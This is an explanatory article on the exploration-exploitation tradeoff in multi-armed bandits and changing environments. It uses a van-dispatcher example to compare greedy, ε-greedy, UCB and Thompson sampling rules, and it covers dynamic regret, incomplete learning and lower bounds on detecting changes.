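# Exploration and exploitation in changing environments, and how agents settle too early on a fixed strategy

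## What do exploration, exploitation and a changing environment mean?

An agent that learns from reward can exploit or explore each time it acts. Exploitation means taking the action that has given the best rewards so far. Exploration means trying another action to learn how rewarding it is. Exploring usually means accepting a lower expected reward now, based on current estimates, for information that may improve later decisions. Doctors comparing treatments, shops setting prices and websites choosing headlines all have to divide their actions between the two. Researchers first developed the theory for environments that stay the same, and many of its best-known methods depend on that assumption.

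### The bandit problem

The simplest mathematical version of the choice between exploring and exploiting is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with different payout rates and can learn the rates only by playing. In the standard form, which Slivkins (2019) sets out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, there are K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the agent picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward, which is between 0 and 1. In the basic version, each arm draws its rewards independently from a distribution that never changes.

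The dilemma arises because an agent sees only the result of the option it chose. A website that shows a visitor one headline, for example, never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on another. An investor, by contrast, can look up how every stock moved, including those they didn't buy, so they never need to buy a stock just to learn about it.

Suppose a dispatcher sends delivery vans across a city by one of three roads. An on-time van earns a reward of 1 and a late van earns 0. So far, 600 of 1,000 vans on road A have arrived on time, 400 of 1,000 on road B, and 2 of 5 on road C. The counts come from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), which uses them for three unnamed actions.

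Roads B and C have the same observed rate, 0.4, but the dispatcher knows far more about B. After 1,000 vans, B's true rate is almost certainly close to 0.4, while C, after only five, could still turn out to be better than A. On current estimates, sending a van on either road instead of A loses 0.2 of an on-time delivery. With C, what the dispatcher learns might make up for that loss over thousands of later vans. The dispatcher learns almost nothing from another van on B, as long as the roads stay as they are.

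### Four rules for choosing

Under a greedy rule, the dispatcher picks the arm with the highest estimated reward, here road A. Since A has such a long record, a few late vans will hardly change its estimate, and the dispatcher will probably never use C again.

The ε-greedy rule (epsilon-greedy) follows the greedy choice with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an arm at random, each with equal probability.

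Upper confidence bound rules, or UCB, add a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and pick the arm with the highest total. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, write the score of an arm in round t as

average reward + B √(ξ ln t / N),

where N is the number of times the agent has played the arm, B is an upper bound on the reward and ξ is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. With B = 1 and ξ = 1/2 the bonus becomes √(ln t / 2N). After 2,005 vans it comes to 0.06 for roads A and B and 0.87 for road C, so C gets the next van. (The original algorithm, UCB1, has ξ = 2, which doubles every bonus and leaves the order of the three roads unchanged.)

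Thompson sampling, developed in 1933 for designing clinical trials, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true rate. It draws one rate at random from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. It therefore picks each arm with the probability, given the data, that the arm is the best. For the three roads, Russo and colleagues put these probabilities at about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The 0.18 for C follows from a uniform prior and two successes in five, which give a beta(3, 4) distribution. Their tutorial prints beta(4, 6) for this arm, which would give about 0.10.

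| | Road A | Road B | Road C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time / vans sent | 600 / 1,000 | 400 / 1,000 | 2 / 5 |
| Greedy: chance of the next van | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy with ε = 0.1: chance of the next van | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| UCB with ξ = 1/2: score | 0.66 | 0.46 | 1.27 |
| Thompson sampling: chance of the next van | 0.82 | about 0 | 0.18 |

Russo and colleagues criticise ε-greedy for wasting trials, because it tries road B as often as road C even though B has almost no chance of being the best. The criticism is sound if the rates are fixed. But if B can improve, the vans sent down it would reveal the improvement, and of the four rules only ε-greedy with a constant ε keeps sending them at a steady rate.

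### Regret against a fixed arm and against a moving one

Researchers compare rules by their regret, which is the expected reward an agent loses relative to a benchmark. When rates are fixed, the benchmark is the best arm. Regret after T rounds is T times the best arm's mean reward, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms the agent chose. If the true on-time rates are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, every van on B adds 0.2 to regret, every van on C adds 0.1, and a van on A adds nothing. A good rule makes regret grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

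Once rates change, "the best arm" can mean two things. Suppose the dispatcher sends another 1,000 vans, and the city widens road B after the first 600.

| | Road A | Road B | Road C | Best road each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-time rate, vans 1–600 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A, 0.6 |
| On-time rate, vans 601–1,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | B, 0.8 |
| Expected on-time vans in total | 600 | 560 | 500 | 680 |

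A dispatcher who sticks to road A gets 600 vans through on time. No other single road would have done better over the whole run, so the dispatcher's regret against the best fixed arm is zero. An agent that always took the best road at that moment would have got 680 through, so the dispatcher's dynamic regret is 80 deliveries. Dynamic regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the highest mean reward available in that round minus the mean reward of the arm the agent chose.

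The gap can keep growing. If road B falls back to 0.4 after van 1,000 and the pattern repeats, road A remains the best single road. Regret against the fixed arm stays at zero, while dynamic regret grows by 80 with every 1,000 vans. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) make the general point in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that low regret against a fixed arm does not guarantee low dynamic regret, and that the difference between the two can grow in proportion to T.

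The fixed benchmark is still useful, because algorithms can come close to it even when rewards follow no pattern. They can't be expected to do that against the moving benchmark. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) describes a benchmark that can switch arms a limited number of times, which covers the range between the fixed benchmark and the moving one. In the road example, one well-timed switch is enough to collect all 680 deliveries. But dynamic regret is the relevant measure of whether an agent notices that a neglected option has improved, because an agent that never notices can score perfectly against the fixed benchmark.

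### How an environment changes, and by how much

A non-stationary environment has reward distributions that change over time. In the bandit setting, a change is easy to miss because an arm's reward rate can move while nobody is playing it. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, points out that low variance makes an arm easier to estimate but does not remove the need to monitor arms that may improve unobserved. If vans on road B all took exactly the same time today, the dispatcher could learn that time by sending one van, but would still have to send another next month to check whether it had changed.

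Some changes are abrupt, such as the widening of road B. Garivier and Moulines study environments in which the reward distributions stay constant for a while and then change at unknown moments, called breakpoints. They measure the difficulty of such an environment by the number of breakpoints before round T.

Other changes are gradual, as when traffic builds up on a road over a year. Counting breakpoints makes little sense there, because every round brings a small change. Besbes and colleagues instead add up the sizes of the changes. For each pair of consecutive rounds they take the largest change in any arm's mean reward, and they sum these over the whole run:

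V = Σ (from t = 1 to T − 1) of maxₖ |μₜ₊₁(k) − μₜ(k)|,

where μₜ(k) is the mean reward of arm k in round t. The variation budget is a cap on this sum. Within the cap the means may move as often as they like, a feature that *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) also takes as the mark of a continuously changing environment.

In the table above, road B jumps once from 0.4 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, so there is one breakpoint and a total variation of 0.4. If road B had instead climbed by 0.001 per van over 400 vans, the variation would still be 0.4, but the strict count of changes would be 400. If road C dropped from 0.5 to 0.3 at the same moment B jumped, the variation would again be 0.4, because only the largest change in a round counts. If C dropped at another time, there would be two breakpoints and a variation of 0.6, even though C's drop makes no difference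 to a dispatcher choosing between A and B. Both measures have this limitation because they track changes in the rewards, and even a large change may leave the best arm the same.

A third source of change is other learners. Suppose that rival firms also discover the wider road B and move their vans there. The road fills up, its on-time rate falls, and some of the rivals return to road A, which then slows down. The roads themselves are the same, but each firm's learning changes the environment of the others. The two measures above fit this case less well because they describe a path of mean rewards that does not depend on what the agent does, whereas a large enough fleet would add to the congestion. The nearest standard model is what Slivkins calls adversarial rewards, in which rewards may be arbitrary, as if an opponent had picked them to fool the algorithm. That is too pessimistic for rival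 dispatchers, who only want their own vans to arrive on time. Game theory offers a closer model, in which several agents learn from repeated play against each other.

### States and policies

A bandit agent faces the same arms in every round, whatever it did before. In reinforcement learning more generally, the agent moves between states. A state is the situation in which the agent acts, and its action affects both the reward and the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. The dispatcher would be a reinforcement-learning agent if the job were to steer vans from junction to junction, because each turn determines which streets a van can reach next. A bandit is the special case of reinforcement learning with a single state.

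An environment with states can change in more ways. Its dynamics can shift as well as its rewards, so a turn that used to lead to the bridge may now end at a barrier. Exploration also gets harder, because the agent may need a sequence of unusual actions to reach anything new. Even in a plain route-choice problem, exploring poorly can slow learning. Russo and colleagues simulated a road network with 184,756 possible routes and found that ε-greedy learned far more slowly than Thompson sampling, because it picked exploratory routes without considering how much it could learn from them.

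### Two meanings of premature convergence

An agent converges when it settles on one strategy. "Premature convergence" is a standard term in evolutionary computation, where a program improves a population of candidate solutions by selection, recombination and mutation. If a slightly better candidate spreads through the population too fast, the candidates become nearly identical and recombining them produces nothing better, although better solutions exist. Researchers in policy-gradient learning, which adjusts a policy's action probabilities directly in the direction of higher reward, were also interested early on in preserving variety. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested a method with a built-in strategy for maximising entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. The method did especially well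 on hierarchically organised tasks.

In the evolutionary sense, the agent settles on an option that was never the best. Russo and colleagues show how easily this happens to a greedy rule. Their three arms have fixed success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. Suppose it tries the worst arm first and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that arm rises while the other two stay at 0.5, so it plays the worst arm again. With more plays the estimate approaches the true value of 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the agent never switches. It estimates the arm it plays accurately, but its estimates for the two untried arms are too low. In 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 rounds each, the greedy rule's average loss per round did not approach zero, while Thompson sampling had found the best arm by the final round in the vast majority of runs.

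In a changing environment, an agent can also stay with an option that used to be the best, as the dispatcher does by keeping to road A after road B is widened. "Premature" fits this case less well, because the dispatcher had evidence from 1,000 vans against B and was right to settle on A at the time. That evidence is now out of date. The agent may not notice this because it no longer tries B, or it may try B but still rank it too low because the old results outweigh the new ones in its average. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) calls this delay "belief inertia".

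More trials at the start protect an agent against settling on an arm that was never best, but not against a later change in the environment. If the agent weights all its observations equally, the extra trials also slow its recovery from such a change, because new results have to outweigh every early trial of road B.

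## Why do agents that maximise reward stop exploring?

If the environment never changes, an agent that maximises reward should explore less and less. Each van that the dispatcher sends down a slower road makes some deliveries late, and after enough vans the dispatcher can be almost sure how the roads rank. But the dispatcher can't safely stop exploring altogether, because even a small chance of having picked the wrong road matters if the mistake would go on delaying deliveries forever.

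In 1952, the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed a way to meet both demands. The National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes his scheme for two arms, which plays the arm with the higher average reward so far, except at a sparse set of times fixed in advance, when it plays whichever arm has had fewer trials. If those times were rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, there would be 100 forced trials by round 10,000 (1% of rounds) and 1,000 by round 1,000,000 (0.1%). Robbins showed that the average reward per round under his scheme approaches the mean of the better arm. Both estimates keep improving because the forced trials never end, but these trials become so rare that the average reward lost to them per round approaches zero.

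### How few trials are enough

Robbins's scheme leaves open how sparse the trials can be. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, gave the answer. They considered rules that do well on every problem of a given kind, meaning that regret always grows more slowly than any power of t. (This excludes a dispatcher who always takes road A, who has no regret if A happens to be best and a great deal if it isn't.) Any such rule must, in the long run, play each inferior arm at least about

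ln t / d(p, q)

times by round t. Here p is the inferior arm's success rate, q is the best arm's, and d measures how easily data can tell the two rates apart:

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The logarithm comes from weighing the loss from another trial against the loss from a permanent mistake. Suppose road B has had an on-time rate of 0.4 so far and road A has a reliable 0.6. B may actually be as good as A or slightly better, and only have been unlucky. The probability that N vans on such a road would have an on-time rate as low as 0.4 is roughly e^(−N·d). If the dispatcher gives up on B wrongly, the loss can continue for all t rounds, so the probability of that error has to be about 1/t to keep the expected loss small. Setting e^(−N·d) equal to 1/t gives N = ln t / d.

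For road B, d(0.4, 0.6) is 0.081, so the dispatcher needs about 12.3 ln t trials, which is 114 by round 10,000 and 170 by round 1,000,000. Road C, with a true rate of 0.5, is harder to tell from A and needs about 49 ln t trials, or 677 by round 1,000,000. The remaining vans, roughly 999,000 of them, can go down road A.

Lai and Robbins also found rules that achieve this minimum in the long run, so the formula gives the least exploration a good learner can do. In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (1987), Lai proved that certain rules based on upper confidence bounds are optimal in this long-run sense, and found in simulations that they also work very well over runs of moderate length.

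### The lengthening waits of a UCB agent

UCB has no explicit instruction to explore less. Its exploration thins out because of the way the bonus changes. Take the bonus √(ln t / 2N) and the gap of 0.2 between roads A and B. After thousands of rounds road A has so many trials that its own bonus is close to zero. Road B then gets a van only when its bonus makes up the gap:

√(ln t / 2N) = 0.2, which gives N = 12.5 ln t.

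This is almost the same as the Lai–Robbins figure for these two roads. Between trials of road B, N stays the same and B's bonus grows only because ln t grows. For N to rise by one, ln t has to rise by 1/12.5, or 0.08, which means t grows by about 8%. The wait for the next van on road B is therefore about 8% of the rounds so far, or about 830 rounds at round 10,000 and 83,000 at round 1,000,000.

These figures leave out road A's small bonus and assume both averages equal the true rates. Counting A's bonus shortens the two waits to about 560 and 73,000 rounds, but they still grow nearly in proportion to t. The original UCB1, whose bonus is twice as large, makes four times as many trials, and its waits are about 2% of the elapsed time.

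These waits work well in an unchanging environment. Over a million vans, the agent sends about 173 down road B, and about 35 fewer deliveries arrive on time as a result. But the length of the waits depends on how long the agent has been running, not on how quickly the roads might change. After a million rounds, the agent checks road B about a hundredth as often as it did at round 10,000.

### Three exploration schedules

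The designer of an ε-greedy agent sets its exploration rate, ε, and decides whether and how ε falls over time. Three common choices are to keep ε constant, set it to c/t for some constant c, or multiply it by a fixed factor after each step. The table gives the expected number of exploratory steps for an example of each. In the second example, ε stays at 1 until 10/t falls below 1.

| | Constant: ε = 0.1 | Falling as 10/t | Multiplied by 0.995 each step, from 1 |
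|---|---|---|---|
| By step 2,000 | 200 | 62 | 200 |
| By step 10,000 | 1,000 | 79 | 200 |
| By step 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 125 | 200 |
| In an endless run | no limit | no limit | 200 |

With the constant schedule, the agent keeps exploring at the same rate. If A and B are the only roads, half of its exploratory vans go to B, so it loses an average of 0.01 deliveries per van, or 10,000 deliveries per million vans. Its regret grows in proportion to t, however much it has learned.

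Under the 10/t schedule, the agent explores less and less often but never stops. It makes about 46 exploratory steps between rounds 10,000 and 1,000,000, and would make about another 46 between rounds 1,000,000 and 100,000,000. As with UCB, the typical wait between exploratory steps grows in proportion to the time that has passed.

With exponential decay, the expected total number of exploratory steps is finite. The sum 1 + 0.995 + 0.995² + … equals 1/(1 − 0.995), which is 200. In a million steps, this agent explores more than the 10/t agent, which would need nearly two billion steps to reach 200. But the agent with exponential decay does almost all of its exploration early. The expected number of exploratory steps after step 2,000 is 200 × 0.995^2,000, which is less than 0.01.

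If an agent's exploration probabilities add up to a finite total, it eventually stops exploring for good. The sum of the probabilities after step n is the expected number of exploratory steps still to come, and the chance of even one more can't be larger than that. This sum shrinks to zero as n grows, so with probability 1 there is a last exploratory step. Under a c/t schedule, the sum after any step is infinite. When c = 1, the chance that the agent doesn't explore at all from step t + 1 to step 2t is one half for any t. The chance that it gets through k such doublings without exploring is 1/2ᵏ, which falls towards zero as k grows, so with probability 1 it explores again.

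Even in a fixed environment, a finite amount of exploration may not be enough to identify the best option. The 200 exploratory steps give each of two roads about a hundred vans, which is plenty to distinguish a rate of 0.6 from 0.4 but far too few to distinguish 0.6 from 0.58. Schedules of this kind are common in deep reinforcement learning, usually with a small minimum value for ε.

The c/t schedule also has a weakness, because the right c depends on the gap between the arms, which the designer doesn't know. If c is too small, the agent learns too slowly. A safer schedule lowers ε roughly in proportion to 1/t^(1/3), which works for any gap but leads to around 15,000 exploratory steps in a million. UCB avoids this extra exploration because it needs no schedule and adjusts how often it tries each arm based on the results.

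### When greedy learning gets stuck

Once an exponential schedule has run out, the agent is greedy. An agent that is greedy from the start can abandon the best arm after trying it once. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021) illustrate this in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* with two arms whose success rates are 0.9 and 0.1. The agent tries each once. With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the good arm fails and the bad arm succeeds. The good arm's average is then 0, and the bad arm's average stays above 0 because of its one success, so the agent never returns to the good arm.

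This is much more likely when the arms' success rates are closer together. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A greedy dispatcher who starts with one van on each of roads A and B therefore loses at least 32,000 on-time deliveries per million on average, about three times as many as with a constant ε of 0.1. Most runs lose almost nothing, but about one in six loses 200,000.

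More trials at the start help less than one might expect. They quickly make it unlikely that the best arm fails every initial trial, but the agent can still abandon the arm because of a poor average. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general proof that the greedy rule fails in ordinary bandit problems. In its model, customers take turns reading all earlier reviews and choosing one of two products. Each customer benefits from others' experiments but has no reason to experiment, so together they behave like a greedy agent. With some probability, which depends on the gap between the products, nearly all of them end up buying the worse one. This probability does not shrink exponentially as the number of initial reviews grows.

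Banihashem and colleagues find that the failures remain even when customers are somewhat optimistic or pessimistic, as long as their estimates stay within confidence intervals of a fixed confidence level. This explains why UCB has ln t in its bonus. Without it, an arm's score would stay the same for as long as nobody played the arm, so a leading arm whose score had settled at a higher value would be played for ever. Because ln t grows without limit, every neglected arm eventually gets another trial. In the customer model, even a small fraction of optimists, who judge each product by the top of its confidence interval, can greatly reduce the loss.

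### When greedy learning succeeds

Greedy learning can still work if results from one arm carry information about the others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the exact condition for this when the agent knows a finite list of possible reward functions, each of which assigns a mean reward to every arm. The greedy agent picks the function that best fits its data and plays that function's best arm. It succeeds, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than t whatever its initial data, if and only if the problem is "self-identifiable". A problem is self-identifiable if knowing the exact mean reward of any inferior arm is enough to show that the arm is inferior.

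Suppose the dispatcher knows that the on-time rates of roads A and B add up to 1. After sending enough vans down B, the dispatcher learns that its rate is 0.4, so A's must be 0.6, and switches to A without having to try it first. Without that knowledge, a rate of 0.4 on B is compatible with a rate of either 0.6 or 0.3 on A. Slivkins and colleagues call the 0.3 possibility a decoy, meaning a false account of the rewards that is correct about B but wrongly makes B the best road. If a few unlucky vans on A make the decoy look true, the dispatcher chooses B, where even a million results would fit the decoy and give no evidence of the mistake.

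Slivkins and colleagues prove that if the greedy agent starts with one trial of each arm, a decoy has a positive probability of trapping it for ever. They also show that self-identifiable problems are easy in general, because any algorithm succeeds on them if it avoids arms it has already identified, with high confidence, as inferior. Greedy learning fails on almost all problems of several standard kinds, including those in which an arm's mean reward is a linear function of its features. Results are mixed when the agent sees information about each case before it chooses, such as who is visiting a website. Greedy learning succeeds there if the rewards are linear and the visitors are varied enough, because the differences between visitors lead the agent to try different arms.

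In these results, "fails" means only that regret grows in proportion to t, and the guaranteed probability of getting trapped may be tiny. An agent with few rounds to play may reasonably ignore such a risk, and Jedor and colleagues defend the greedy rule on similar grounds. They compared greedy with UCB in simulations with different numbers of arms and rounds, where the arms' means were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy did better when there were many arms and relatively few rounds, but UCB overtook it over long enough runs. With many arms, several are nearly as good as the best, and greedy soon settles on one of them while UCB is still working through its first trials.

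The number of rounds before a specialised algorithm has a better guarantee than greedy varies enormously. In one setting, where the arms are points on a line and neighbouring points have similar rewards, Jedor and colleagues' guarantee for greedy is better than that of a leading specialised algorithm up to about 12,000 rounds. If the agent doesn't know how similar neighbouring rewards are, greedy has the better guarantee up to about 10^46 rounds, which no agent will ever reach. These guarantees are worst-case limits on regret, so they don't show which method does better on a typical problem, although greedy also did well in the paper's simulations. This defence of greedy depends on having many good substitutes, so that missing the best arm reduces reward only slightly, and a dispatcher choosing between two roads doesn't have them.

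### Why an optimal agent may never learn the truth

Greedy agents get stuck because they ignore the value of information. But an agent that calculates this value perfectly can also get stuck if it discounts the future. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, a reward n rounds from now counts for βⁿ times as much as the same reward now. If β = 0.9, a gain of 0.2 in every round from now on is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 in total.

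Suppose the dispatcher knows that road A's rate is exactly 0.6. A new road's rate is either 0.8 or 0.4, which the dispatcher considers equally likely. The first three vans on it are all late. A late van is three times as likely on a poor road as on a good one, so the odds are now 27 to 1 that the road is poor.

A fourth van on the new road isn't worth sending, even if we assume that it would settle whether the road is good. With probability 1/28 the road is good and the discovery is worth 2, an expected gain of 0.07. With probability 27/28 the road is poor and sending the van loses 0.2, an expected loss of 0.19. A real van would provide less information than we assumed, so the dispatcher should go back to road A. Vans on road A provide no information about the new road, so the odds remain 27 to 1 and the same calculation gives the same answer in every later round. If the new road is in fact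 good, the dispatcher still abandons it with a probability of at least 0.2³, or 0.008, and then uses the worse road for ever.

A more patient dispatcher makes this mistake less often. With β = 0.99, a permanent gain of 0.2 is worth 20, and by the same calculation the dispatcher should give up on a road only after five late vans in a row. On a good road, the probability of this is 0.00032. But for any β below 1, some run of bad luck justifies giving up.

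Economists call this outcome incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who chooses among a fixed set of prices without knowing how customers respond to them. He showed that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never find out which price is best. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the question to a wide class of problems with discounting. They proved that the agent's beliefs always converge, but not always to the truth, and that complete learning is optimal in only some of these problems.

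For a bandit with independent arms, the optimal policy under discounting uses the Gittins index, a score for each arm calculated from that arm's own record. The agent plays the arm with the highest score. For normally distributed rewards, Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits*, describe the index as the arm's expected reward plus a "learning premium" that rises with uncertainty. This resembles the UCB score, except that the premium doesn't grow while the arm is idle. Once the agent has moved to an arm it already knows perfectly, no score ever changes again. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, analysed a general model of this kind, in which discounting leads the optimal index policy to incomplete learning.

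Discounting makes the difference because it limits the loss from a permanent mistake. For the dispatcher with β = 0.9, that loss is 2 deliveries, so a small enough chance of error doesn't justify another trial. Lai and Robbins count every future round in full, so the loss grows with t and eventually justifies another trial at any fixed chance of error, however small. The discounting dispatcher hasn't converged prematurely by its own standard, because stopping maximises its discounted reward. It may still end up with a false belief, and would look mistaken to anyone who gives more weight to later deliveries.

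A limited interest in the future can have the same effect in a group. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, changed the model of customers and reviews so that each person makes several choices in a row. This gives customers a reason to experiment, because what they learn from one purchase can improve the next. If each choice has a small cost, the group can still fail to learn which product is better. This happens with positive probability on every problem covered by the main theorem, whatever the fixed number of choices per person. Once the evidence against a product is strong enough, nobody makes enough purchases of their own for trying it to be worthwhile.

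A designer can force complete learning, but the agent gives up some reward. Cohen and Treetanthiploet built a rule that picks arms at random, favouring those with higher scores, and proved that its uncertainty about every arm eventually goes to zero. In simulations with 50 arms and 2,000 rounds, the agent identified the best few arms but kept choosing among them at random, so its regret kept rising. A version that always played the highest-scoring arm settled on the best one.

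### The hot stove effect

The same asymmetry appears in how people and organisations learn from experience. An agent that overrates an option chooses it again and discovers the mistake, but one that underrates an option avoids it and never corrects the error. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on one, even a cold one. They showed that repeating whatever has worked can make people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change, behaviour usually explained by character or culture.

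Suppose 100 dispatchers each send one van down a new road with a true on-time rate of 0.5. About 50 of the vans are late, and their dispatchers estimate the rate at 0 and never use the road again. The other 50 dispatchers each send 99 more vans, and their estimates end up close to 0.5. The average estimate across all 100 dispatchers is about 0.25, half the true rate, although every dispatcher recorded the results correctly. This would not happen on a road where every van earned exactly half the reward, because the first result would match the average. The dispatchers therefore seem to dislike variable roads, even though none of them has a preference about risk.

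Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the argument to agents that still choose an option they think is inferior, but less often. Suppose the 50 unlucky dispatchers each send 9 more vans instead of none. Their estimates recover to about 0.45 on average, and the average for the whole group rises to about 0.48, still below the true value. UCB also tries arms less often when they look worse, so after a bad start its estimate of an arm stays too low for a while. It eventually corrects the error by trying the arm again occasionally, but these trials become less frequent as the run goes on.

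## What does a change cost an agent that has stopped exploring?

If road B improves just after a UCB agent has checked it, the agent can't find out until its next check, which after a million vans is about 73,000 vans away. If B's on-time rate has risen from 0.4 to 0.8 while A's is still 0.6, the agent loses an average of 0.2 on-time deliveries for each van it sends on A, or about 14,600 during the wait. It had lost only about 35 by exploring road B over the whole run.

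Garivier and Moulines proved that no rule can explore as little as UCB and still detect changes promptly. The proof appears in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (2011), the published version of their 2008 paper.

### Hiding a change in a random block

Their proof compares two environments. In the first, road A's rate stays at 0.6 and road B's at 0.4, and the agent sends an expected N vans down B in T rounds. For UCB over a million rounds, N is about 173. The second environment divides the run into M equal blocks and is the same as the first except in one block, chosen at random, when B's rate rises to 0.8.

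The two environments are identical until the chosen block begins, so the agent behaves the same way in both up to that point. After that, the agent can detect the change only through the vans it sends down B. If nothing changed, the UCB agent would send an average of 2.3 vans down B in each of the 74 blocks of about 13,500 vans.

The function d from the Lai–Robbins formula measures how much the agent can learn from those vans. Each van on B contributes d(0.4, 0.8) = 0.38, so a block contributes about 0.89. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then implies that the probability of any event, including any choice the agent makes, can differ between the two environments by at most √(0.89/2), or about two-thirds.

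On average across the blocks, the agent can therefore send at most about two-thirds of a block's vans down B, plus the two or so it would have sent anyway. At least 4,500 vans still go down A and lose 0.2 deliveries each, or about 900 in total. Since this is an average over every block where the change could fall, at least one block must produce a loss that large.

The choice of 74 blocks makes the bound as strong as possible. In longer blocks the agent has more to lose, but it also sends more vans down B and is likelier to notice. In general, the best choice gives a loss of at least about

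8δT / (27αN),

where δ is the amount by which the improved arm beats the previous best and α is the value of d for its old and new rates. (The paper prints a larger constant, 16/27 in the proof and 2/3 in the theorem, but the argument as given yields 8/27. The dependence on T and N is the same.)

Every van on B adds 0.2 to the agent's regret when nothing changes, so N can't be larger than that regret divided by 0.2. The loss after a hidden change is therefore at least of order T divided by the regret in the unchanging environment. For UCB, that regret grows like ln T, so the loss is at least of order T/ln T, which is almost proportional to the length of the run.

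An agent can reduce this loss by exploring more, but then it loses more when nothing changes. The table shows the formula's results for the two roads across a million vans.

| Vans sent down B if nothing changes | Regret if nothing changes | Minimum average loss in the block where B improves |
|---|---|---|
| 173 (UCB) | 35 | 900 |
| 880 | 176 | 176 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 15 |

The two losses are both 176, a figure that grows with the square root of T. No rule can keep both losses below order √T. The agent in the last row detects the change quickly, but its exploration adds to its loss in all the other blocks as well.

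Earlier lower bounds of order √T for bandits take the worst case over all reward distributions, in which the arms become harder to tell apart as T grows. In this proof, the roads' average rewards differ by 0.2 however long the run is. A few dozen vans would usually be enough to reveal that B had improved, if the agent sent them at the right time.

Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021) give a simpler version for two arms with normally distributed noise in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*, taken from a textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári. If a rule's regret R over T rounds in a fixed environment grows more slowly than T, then for large enough T there is an environment with at most two changes in which the rule's regret is at least T/(22R). They explain that an agent guarding against an abrupt change has to keep checking every inferior arm frequently.

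### A quick reaction and a slow one

Garivier and Moulines also simulated UCB on three arms for 10,000 rounds. Arms 1 and 2 succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 throughout. Arm 3 starts at 0.4, jumps to 0.9 at round 3,000 and drops back to 0.4 at round 5,000. The agent should therefore play arm 1, switch to arm 3 for 2,000 rounds, and then return to arm 1.

UCB reacted very quickly to the first change but took a very long time to return to arm 1 after the second. Garivier and Moulines attribute the quick reaction to arm 3's confidence interval, which was still wide at round 3,000. A rough calculation shows how much the agent's past results matter. It uses the bonus √(ln t / 2N) and assumes that each arm's average matches its true rate.

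By round 3,000 the agent has played arm 1 about 2,700 times and arm 3 about 210 times. Arm 3 has the lower average but the larger bonus, so the two scores are nearly equal, and the agent tries arm 3 about once every 35 rounds. After the jump, a success on arm 3 raises its average by about 0.003 and lowers its bonus by only a tenth as much. Arm 3 moves ahead after a few successes, and the agent keeps playing it. A delay of 35 rounds means about 14 fewer successes.

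By round 5,000 the agent has about 2,200 results from arm 3, with an average of about 0.855. The arm's success rate is now 0.4, but the agent still plays it in every round. The average would take about 7,800 more plays to fall to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remain. Arm 1 has the larger bonus by then, so the agent switches sooner, at roughly the end of the run. The delay can lose the agent up to 500 successes, more than thirty times as many as the first delay.

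During the second delay, the agent keeps ranking arm 3 first because it averages the arm's new results with the 2,000 from its good period. Too little exploration can't explain this delay, since the agent collects thousands of results from arm 3 after the change, with a success rate of 0.4.

Jones and colleagues show a similar failure with two arms, where all the reward comes from the first arm in the first half of the run and from the second arm in the second half. UCB soon learns that the second arm has become good, but its estimate of the first arm stays too high, and its regret keeps climbing after the switch.

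### How one breakpoint defeats three common rules

In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor worked out how much reward an agent can lose to such delays when the environment changes only once. Their examples have no random noise, and each arm gives a fixed reward before the change and a fixed reward after it.

Explore-then-commit is the easiest rule to defeat, because it tries each of K arms m times and then plays the arm with the highest average for the rest of the run. Suppose one arm pays 1 during the trials and the others pay 0, but as soon as the trials end, that arm drops to 0 and another rises to 1. The agent forgoes (K − 1)m in reward during the trials and 1 in every later round, a total of T − m over T rounds. With two arms, ten trials of each and 1,000 rounds, it forgoes 990 of a possible 1,000.

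Mendelson and Tadmor prove that an ε-greedy agent that averages its whole history can lose at least T/8 for any constant ε, even though the agent never stops trying the other arms.

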